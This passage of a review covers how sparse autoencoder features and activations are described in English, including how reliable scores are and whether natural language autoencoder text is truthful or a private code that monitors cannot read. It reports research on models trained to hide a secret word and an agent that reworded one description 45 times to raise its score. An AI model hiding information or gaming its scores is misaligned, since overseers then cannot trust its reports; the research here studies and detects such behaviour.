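| 99% | about 1,300 | 20 |
| 99.9% | about 130 | 20 |
| 99.99% | about 13 | 20 |

In practice, requiring more confident predictions also means missing more active features. When EleutherAI counted only predictions that Llama made with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 features remained, and hardly any of them were active. A larger version of Llama did little better, recognising 44% of the active features. Even for features that were known to be active, the correlation between predicted and real strength was only about 0.2. Replacing the encoder entirely with descriptions almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance.

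Part of the damage comes from the autoencoder, whose reconstructions are imperfect even with the correct strengths. Strongly active features, which matter most, were also easier to recognise from their descriptions. Keeping only the strongest fifth of the active features preserved much of Gemma's behaviour.

The false alarms matter only to someone who has to work out from the descriptions which features are active. A researcher who runs the encoder already knows which 50 are active and wants to know how they relate to the text, and a rough phrase may be enough for that. But rebuilding a network's behaviour from an explanation is a fair test of how much the explanation captures. The formulas for the small network that does clock arithmetic passed this test. Nobody has done the same for a whole layer of a large language model, with either formulas or phrases.

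### Many features with the same label

A description can be accurate and still fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two language models that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

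To measure how much a label leaves open, McCann calculated the uncertainty that remains once a reader knows it:

$$H = \sum_{\ell} \frac{n_\ell}{N} \log_2 n_\ell$$

Here *N* is 722, and *n_ℓ* is the number of features with label *ℓ*. A label that belongs to only one feature adds nothing to the sum, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. "Plural nouns" adds 101/722 × log₂ 101, or about 0.93 bits. The total is 2.85 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. Identifying one of the 722 features without a label takes 9.5 bits, so the labels provide about 70% of the information needed.

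The features that share a label behave differently. According to notes that the researchers added to some of the "plural nouns" labels, one feature is active in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages, while some predict "are" or "were". Ordinary scoring cannot detect these differences, because each of the 101 features gets a high score if "plural nouns" predicts when it is active. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. A judge reads the description of one feature and two passages, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and picks the passage that matches the description. If the description fits both equally well, the judge can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test.

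In some ways, the figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. All the labels come from a single collection, and the 15 most common concern grammatical number or gender, so its features are likely to be more alike than a random sample. Of the 106 labels that the researchers used more than once, 60 cover features in different layers, and adding the layer to the label would distinguish some of those features. McCann also allows that there may be good reason for a network to represent the same concept in several layers. On the other hand, labels count as repeated only if their wording is identical, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different.

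Each feature can be identified by a number, so the repeated labels are a problem mainly for someone who takes "plural nouns" as an explanation of one of the 101 features. The label leaves out what distinguishes that feature from the others. Judging by the notes, a few more words could often describe the difference.

### What a low score measures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score does not show whether the problem lies with the feature or with the model describing it. They divide failures by source. Some come from the features themselves. A feature may be active on passages that have nothing in common, or two features may split one concept arbitrarily, as when each is active on its own haphazard selection of mathematical terms. In other cases the describing model misses a real pattern, which may be a shared piece of spelling or a shared topic or tone.

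The score may also be unreliable. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the description's quality. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives their measure of reliability, which is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features, and 0 or below if none of it does. In each cell, the first figure is for the small model Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

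| What changed | Simulation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly affected which features scored well, but choosing a different random set of passages from the same source changed the ranking almost completely. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one set did not reliably overlap with the best ten on another. Averages over many features were much steadier, so an average score can be informative about a whole dictionary. One feature's low score on one set of passages is weak evidence that the feature is hard to describe.

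### Recognising a pattern without describing it

One way to examine a feature separately from the model that describes it is to leave out the description. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a test in which a person sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the intruder that doesn't. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the four passages activated the feature most strongly. They found the intruder more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven.

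They use this result to argue against the assumption that an interpretable feature "must have a meaning succinctly expressible in words". In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a person who spots the intruder among four passages about weights and measures may well be thinking "units of measurement", even though nobody had to state the pattern. The test is also fairly easy, since the intruder is a passage that activates some other feature and seldom resembles the other four as closely as "please stop" resembles "don't stop".

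The results show that most of these features have a pattern that people can recognise, at least where the activation is strong. They also suggest that bad descriptions are partly due to the features themselves. Across the 105 features, people's success at finding intruders correlated at 0.77 with the fuzzing scores of written descriptions. People who saw the passages tended to do badly on the same features as the describing model. The correlation with detection scores was lower, at 0.48.

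A short description can also leave out how strongly a feature activates in different contexts. The phrase "days of the week", for example, doesn't specify which uses of "Tuesday" activate the feature strongly. Paulo and Belrose also used sets of five passages that all activated the same feature, four of them strongly and one weakly. Llama 3.1 70b found the weak one 51% of the time. If most features only marked the presence of one thing, weak and strong passages would look alike and the model would do no better than chance, which is 20%.

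Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of sparse autoencoder features score considerably higher than descriptions of neurons. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. The describing model and the language were the same in both cases, so much of the trouble in 2023 must have come from choosing to describe neurons. But a search for describable directions will find them whether or not the network makes much use of them.

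### Descriptions in a formal language

Huang and colleagues suspected that the vagueness of English was part of the problem. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. The researchers preferred a more formal language but thought people would need special training to read it.

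*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents such a language. It has terms for an exact string (a symbol), all the forms of a word (a lexeme) and a category of meaning (a field), and rules for combining them and restricting them to a context. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` matches a political title followed by a last name. Boggust and colleagues had one model describe features of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 both in this language and in English.

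The formal descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two standard ways of producing English descriptions. When the model described the same feature again from different passages, it gave an identical formal description 33.6% of the time. The figures for the two English methods were 12.2% and 0%. (McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more than handwritten ones. But if a model seldom words the description of one feature the same way twice, exact repetition is a poor test of that.)

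Boggust and colleagues then gave 24 AI experts formal and English descriptions of 12 features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature and one similar phrase that would not. For 9 of the features, the experts did at least as well with the formal description as with the English one. One feature was active on a time followed by "p.m.". The formal description included those letters, and everyone who read it used them, whereas one reader of the English description took it to mean any time in the evening. The participants needed little training and asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the formal ones.

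For a feature that was active on days of the week within full sentences, the English description worked better. People who read `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

The stricter grammar made descriptions clearer but not much more accurate overall, which is evidence against blaming most of the inaccuracy on the vagueness of English. The formal language also still depends on English, because a reader can't apply its term for a field without knowing, for example, what counts as a political title. It didn't help with features that have several unrelated meanings, for which the model produced long lists of alternatives that no reader could make sense of. Ma and colleagues do report better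 descriptions with their own structured format, but they combined it with a method that repeatedly revises each description.

### Better evidence for the describing model

Some descriptions fail even though English has words for the pattern, because the model that wrote them made an avoidable error or had too little information. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes one feature as active on third-person singular verbs. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that sentences written to fit this description did not activate the feature. A model trained specifically to describe features identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia describes another feature as being about web development, but it responds to the programming language Dart.

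The model that writes the descriptions can also test them. OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions based on how the neurons responded. *SAGE* (2025) extends this to sparse autoencoder features, using an agent, which is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out with software tools. The agent proposes several hypotheses about a feature and refines them over repeated experiments.

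A model can also describe a feature from its effects. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They gave a model a blank white image, added a feature's direction to its internal processing of the image, and asked it to describe the image. The model described something that came from the feature rather than the image.

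A description's score is the chance that an image generated from it activates the feature more than an ordinary image does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Google's Gemma 3, descriptions from steering alone scored 0.675. Descriptions from the five most activating images scored up to 0.791, depending on how the images were marked, and descriptions from both kinds of evidence scored up to 0.838. Descriptions from steering alone improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

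Steering was particularly useful for correcting mistakes about context. From the most activating images, the model described one feature as a bird perched on a branch. Steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries, and combining the two gave "Flowering tree branch". Birds often sit on branches, so a model given only photographs can easily name the wrong thing. Looking at effects may also help describe features in language models. Paulo and colleagues found that features with poor descriptions of their inputs tended to have slightly better descriptions of their effects. The tendency was weak, so looking at effects will improve some bad descriptions but probably not most.

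### Human experts and describing agents

Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether experts with time and good tools describe features much better than an automatic procedure, as they should if careless description were the main problem. They studied a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They first checked 50 descriptions by Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, and judged that 19 of them failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input to features that were better described by their effects, two were wrong, and three were too unclear or wordy to be useful. One wordy description used 89 words to list weekdays and times, when the pattern was time information in formal event announcements.

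They then built an agent that could search for activating passages, write its own test sentences, steer the model and revise its description of the feature. They compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features.

| Who wrote the description | Detection score | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

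The experts' low scores do not mean that they understood the features less well. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert noticed that the feature is also active on "thus far" and "to date", stated which word of each phrase activates it, and scored 59%. For another, the expert correctly reported that the feature predicts a next word related to applications. That description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confused the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent had a steering tool for finding effects but seldom used it, since describing effects did not improve its score. It once made 45 attempts at rewording a single description to gain two percentage points.

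They judged the experts' descriptions better by standards they had set themselves, and the sample is small. But the result makes it hard to use a detection score as a measure of how well a phrase explains a feature to a person. The scores also depend on the scoring model, and a more capable model might have made use of the qualifications that this one handled poorly.

The scores also varied with the feature. The best description by any method scored about 92% on average for features with at least half of their total activation on a single token, and about 77% for features where no token accounted for a tenth. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the scores are limited more by the features than by the methods used to describe them. Strong activations often seemed to follow one clear pattern, but the weaker ones, which made up more than 98% of the total, were much noisier.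 The experts had to describe all of this in one or two short sentences. An accurate and complete description may need a paragraph when the weaker activations follow several different patterns.

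## Whether longer free text describes a network's state truthfully

If short phrases fail only because they leave too much out, longer descriptions should do better. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), built by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), tests this. Anthropic, where they work, announced it as a method that "does speak for itself—literally". It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone.

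An NLA describes a whole activation, which usually mixes many features. Its text could describe the mixture accurately without identifying any one feature, so NLAs provide only indirect evidence about single features. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested single features more directly. They gave the first model the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature instead of an activation, and it sometimes wrote a passable description. They also gave existing feature labels to the second model and compared its output with the features' directions, but the match was almost always very poor. They call these trials unscientific and don't know why the first one works at all.

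### Training the two models

Both models start as copies of the network under study. The verbaliser's prompt is a fixed request to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five passages. The reconstructor has only the network's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a learned linear step converts its final activation into an estimate of the original.

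Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the text that the verbaliser writes for it, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from ignoring the text and always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

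$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies do not work, because the verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries. They cut off snippets of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, what a model reading the snippet would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the answer. After this initial training, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

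The rest of the training used reinforcement learning, without any summaries. The verbaliser wrote new descriptions and became more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor could turn into a close match, while the reconstructor learned from those descriptions. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries. For three Claude models, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

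The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE had gone up.

### Evidence that the text carries ordinary meaning

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means a few hundred words can preserve most of the variation in a long list of numbers. But the two models might have achieved this with a private code, in which certain words or their order stood for something no reader would guess. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training.

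*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. When a model that had taken no part in the training reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2% of the way towards the reconstruction for some other activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15% of the way. The reconstructor evidently works almost as well with plain English from an outside model as with text from the model it was trained with.

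The explanations also became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model use only the explanations to answer questions about the original text or the network's behaviour. Its scores improved on all five sets of questions, though some gains were small. On one set, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

Stronger evidence comes from editing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally finished with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two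 results gave them a direction for steering:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{mouse}}) - R(z_{\text{rabbit}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The constant *α* sets the strength of the push. When it was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the rhyme plan.

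Pushing the network towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the effect did not reappear in the public version of the model.

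Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words lead to states that affect the output, but they see no proof that the text describes those states correctly. A belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions and a disposition to give even numbers would all respond to the same intervention in the same way. This objection is fair, but the experiments do show that the reconstructor maps the word "mouse" to a state that makes the network write about mice, which paraphrasing can't show.

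### Claims that the source text does not support

Much of an NLA's text is about the passage the network was reading, so anyone with the passage can check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model pick out and judge these claims. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the passage supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person or thing, and 24% of claims about other details. Most of the false claims were still on topic. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for their themes and checking important findings by other methods, as they did when they used NLAs to audit models before release.

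The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four of them and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. But another language model could use the same explanations to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of their examples suggests how both results are possible. The source stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a sentence giving somebody's real name, but it supplied the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

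Nobody has shown that claims unsupported by the source usually match what the network represents. Such a claim could still be true of the activation, for example if the network encoded the passage incorrectly or was predicting a name that had not yet appeared. But these possibilities don't easily explain three incompatible names for one person.

More training does not solve the problem. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and tracked an index that combined unsupported claims with faults in the writing. This index rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

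### Starting from false descriptions

Other researchers tested how much reconstruction depends on the text being true. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only what Claude wrote at the start. For one NLA, they told Claude to write false statements related to each snippet. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

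The table compares this NLA with one trained in the usual way. A claim counted as plausible if Claude judged it true of the source text, with partial credit for partly true claims.

| Claude's starting descriptions | FVE at the start | Final FVE | Plausible at the start | Plausible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

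The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the second NLA's text very slightly more truthful. In the ordinary NLA, the same training raised the FVE but cut the share of plausible claims by almost two thirds.

The researchers offer two hypotheses. The first is that a few true details are enough for reconstruction. Claude almost always quoted the snippet's last words correctly, even when it made up everything else. Another NLA, which started from only the last paragraph of each of Claude's ordinary descriptions, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second hypothesis is that the false statements vary with the text in regular ways, so a reconstructor can learn which kinds of falsehood, such as ones about textiles or composers, go with which activations.

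Training did remove falsehoods that served no purpose. In another version, the researchers ended every starting description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information and took up part of the 150-token limit. Training therefore discourages useless text, but a false statement can remain if it helps to identify an activation.

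These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's standard settings use 100,000. The Opus 4.6 NLA's text contains far more true claims than the text from any of these NLAs, so the proportions may be quite different for larger models. But its FVE is only 0.61, lower than that of the NLA whose claims were almost all implausible, so a high FVE is clearly not a guide to how much of the text is true.

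### Text that works as a code

An NLA's text can be useful without being true. Suppose the verbaliser always names the day after the correct one. It writes "Wednesday" for activations about Tuesday, and the reconstructor, which learned alongside it, turns "Wednesday" back into an activation about Tuesday. The FVE could be perfect even though every statement about the day was false. Translating the text into French would not expose the error, because a reconstructor that can process French could decode "mercredi" equally well. The paraphrase and translation tests can therefore rule out codes that depend on wording, but not codes in which the meaning is systematically wrong.

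Two other tests would expose it. If an experimenter changed "Wednesday" to "Friday" and steered the network with the difference, the network would write about Thursday, not Friday. A reconstructor that hadn't been trained with this verbaliser would also fail to recover the network's state, because it would treat "Wednesday" as meaning Wednesday.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applied the second test to small NLAs trained on artificial texts whose facts were all known. In all five runs of standard training, the NLA developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Changing this wording made the original reconstructor's output worse in 53% to 89% of cases, but made a separately trained reconstructor's output worse in only 8% to 23%. True claims affected both reconstructors. The false wording was therefore a code specific to the two models that were trained together.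 Nobody has found such codes in the released NLAs, and the success of the "mouse" edit is some evidence that the Opus 4.6 NLA uses at least that word in its normal sense.

In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto found that most details hardly affect the reconstruction. He changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true proportion is probably higher, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But hiding all the content words ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing them didn't, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

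Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion by using the reconstructor to compare each NLA explanation with an alternative text. The test selected whichever text led to the closer match with the activation. It selected the right explanation over explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but over a copy with one claim changed only 60% of the time. With 35 conversations, the margin of error for that 60% runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

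In one of the altered copies, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". On average, a false change of this kind moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees further from the real activation. A light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further, about 30 times as much.

The 60% figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were contradicted or unsupported. If a claim was already false, changing it would replace one falsehood with another, and the original would not be expected to give a better reconstruction. The low score may therefore reflect the poor quality of the explanations as well as the reconstructor's insensitivity. Either way, readers cannot tell from a good reconstruction which individual claims to believe.

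Šekrst and Geld explain the problem by dividing a description into a part that identifies a state and a part that characterises it. Their example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first part. Someone could replace the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording happened to shift the reconstructor's guess.

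Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. But deleting false claims that were on topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, and truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest.

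Rebuilding an activation from a text tests what the text does when a particular network reads it. A text can pass by working as a code, much as the word "lack" made Gemma's answers shorter without telling anyone what the trained word meant. To find out whether the text also describes the network correctly, someone has to work out what it implies when read as ordinary English and check that against the network. As an easy first step, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing one characterising claim and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher can steer the network with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the claim implies.

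### Statements about what causes a behaviour

A description can be true of a network's state and still not explain why the network acts as it does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), including three of the researchers who developed NLAs, tested whether the text helps people or models predict behaviour. In one case, a short program contained a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the experimenters renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names evidently caused most of the errors.

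For many such cases, Karvonen and colleagues asked another language model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. It could read the original conversation and, in one condition, request NLA explanations for up to 32 tokens at a time. The explanations didn't improve its predictions. The NLA's text nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the experimenters changed. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the text stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

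Labelled sparse autoencoder features and a model trained to answer questions about activations did not help either, so the failure is not limited to long descriptions. The conversation already gives a capable reader many clues, which leaves less for any tool to add. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the predicting model intervene on the network, because an intervention could have come close to revealing the answer.

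### Newer training methods

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss. For a given text, the reconstructor's best guess depends only on the average of the activations that the text could describe. Suppose four equally common activations point north, east, south and west. The text "east or west" rules out half of them. But east and west average to zero, and so do all four, so the text gets no more reward than one that gives no information.

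In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the text and a blurred copy of the activation, and must remove the blur. If the blurred copy could be either north or east, the text "east or west" shows that it is east, and so earns a reward. The table shows, for each method, the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
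| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations were better written than before and about as useful for answering questions. Most of their claims were still unsupported, and the new reward, like the old one, does not require claims to be supported.

Dingeto instead changed the network under study, adding a training objective that kept chosen facts easy for a simple classifier to read from the activations. On the artificial texts, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On a small pretrained language model they were correct only about 45% of the time, but a separate classifier could usually tell their true claims from their false ones. The method works only for facts chosen in advance.

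NLAs can also get specific details right. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been further trained to conceal a secret word. They gave an NLA the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model, and its text revealed the word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the NLA's results on models it had not seen. The researchers knew each secret word, so they could check the text.

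## Whether some features lie beyond human vocabulary

A description can easily convey a secret word, since the secret is already a word. Networks may also compute things that people have no words for, but "no words for it" can mean at least four things. A feature may have no single word, as English has none for the Dutch "gezelligheid". An accurate description of it may fill many pages. There may be no accurate description of any length. Or people may be unable to learn the feature, however anyone tries to teach them.

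Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. People can learn to recognise things they can't describe well. Most people can recognise a friend's walk, for example, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Conversely, someone could write down an exact formula over thousands of pixels and never be able to tell by eye which pictures score highly on it.

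### Image features that people cannot see

The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes an image classifier that recognised a picture of a panda. After researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks make such mistakes because they use patterns that people can't see but that really do predict what a picture shows. The usual assumption had been that the networks had fitted random quirks of their training images.

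They define a feature as any function *f* that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In a task with two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if its value correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

This definition is operational, because it doesn't mention what people can see or name. A tail counts as a feature if it helps to predict the class, and so does any pattern of pixels that helps as much. A useful feature is also robust if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most harmful small change to each image:

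$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here *δ* is a change to the pixels, limited to a size that people hardly notice. Suppose dogs are labeled 1 and cats −1, and a feature that is always 1 or −1 matches the label for 80% of the pictures. The average of *y* · *f* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. If an invisible change can always push it to the wrong value, the second average is −1 and the feature is not robust. A person who can't see the change also can't tell that the feature's value has flipped.

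Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks rely on such features by making training sets that look mislabelled. For each image, they picked a target class, altered the image slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A person might see an ordinary photo of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photos. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and on part of ImageNet, a collection of larger photos.

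| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% of the CIFAR-10 photos right. The figures in the last row are lower than those for random targets, but they are stronger evidence that networks learn from the small alterations. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will label the dogs in the test set as cats, so its correct answers must come from whatever the alterations changed.

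Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Gabriel Goh found a little visible information leaking into the images with random targets, and that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", but it also finds that networks learn well from images that look mislabelled.

The result extends to medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets. Networks trained only on apparently mislabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on one set, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on another, where guessing would give 50%. On the first set, training a network to rely on robust features reduced its accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the test images had been blurred or otherwise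 degraded, the same training raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%. The invisible patterns therefore predict well only while conditions stay the same. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that robust networks do better than standard ones even on some unaltered photos.

These experiments show that networks use patterns that people don't notice. They are weaker evidence that the patterns can't be described, because they show the effect of many features together and don't isolate one that somebody could try to describe. The researchers also didn't try to teach people the patterns, for instance by magnifying them.

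Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. This is true of explanations that mention only what people see in a picture. For example, "It has a tail" may be true and still leave out much of what the classifier used. Another kind of description might be faithful, depending on what those features are.

### Noise, signal or artefact

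Buckner argues that a predictive pattern may be an artefact, a by-product of how a system processes its input, rather than a real property of the things in the picture. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps show where the light came from, but it is partly a product of the lens. A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Networks may produce similar by-products.

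Both of these artefacts have short descriptions because people have worked out their causes. If some invisible image features are artefacts too, describing them may require a better theory of networks rather than new words for what pictures contain.

The other possibility Buckner considers is that the features are real but people lack the senses to detect them. Some birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, and may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. A person could still describe those contrasts precisely using an instrument that measures wavelengths, so being unable to perceive a feature doesn't rule out describing it.

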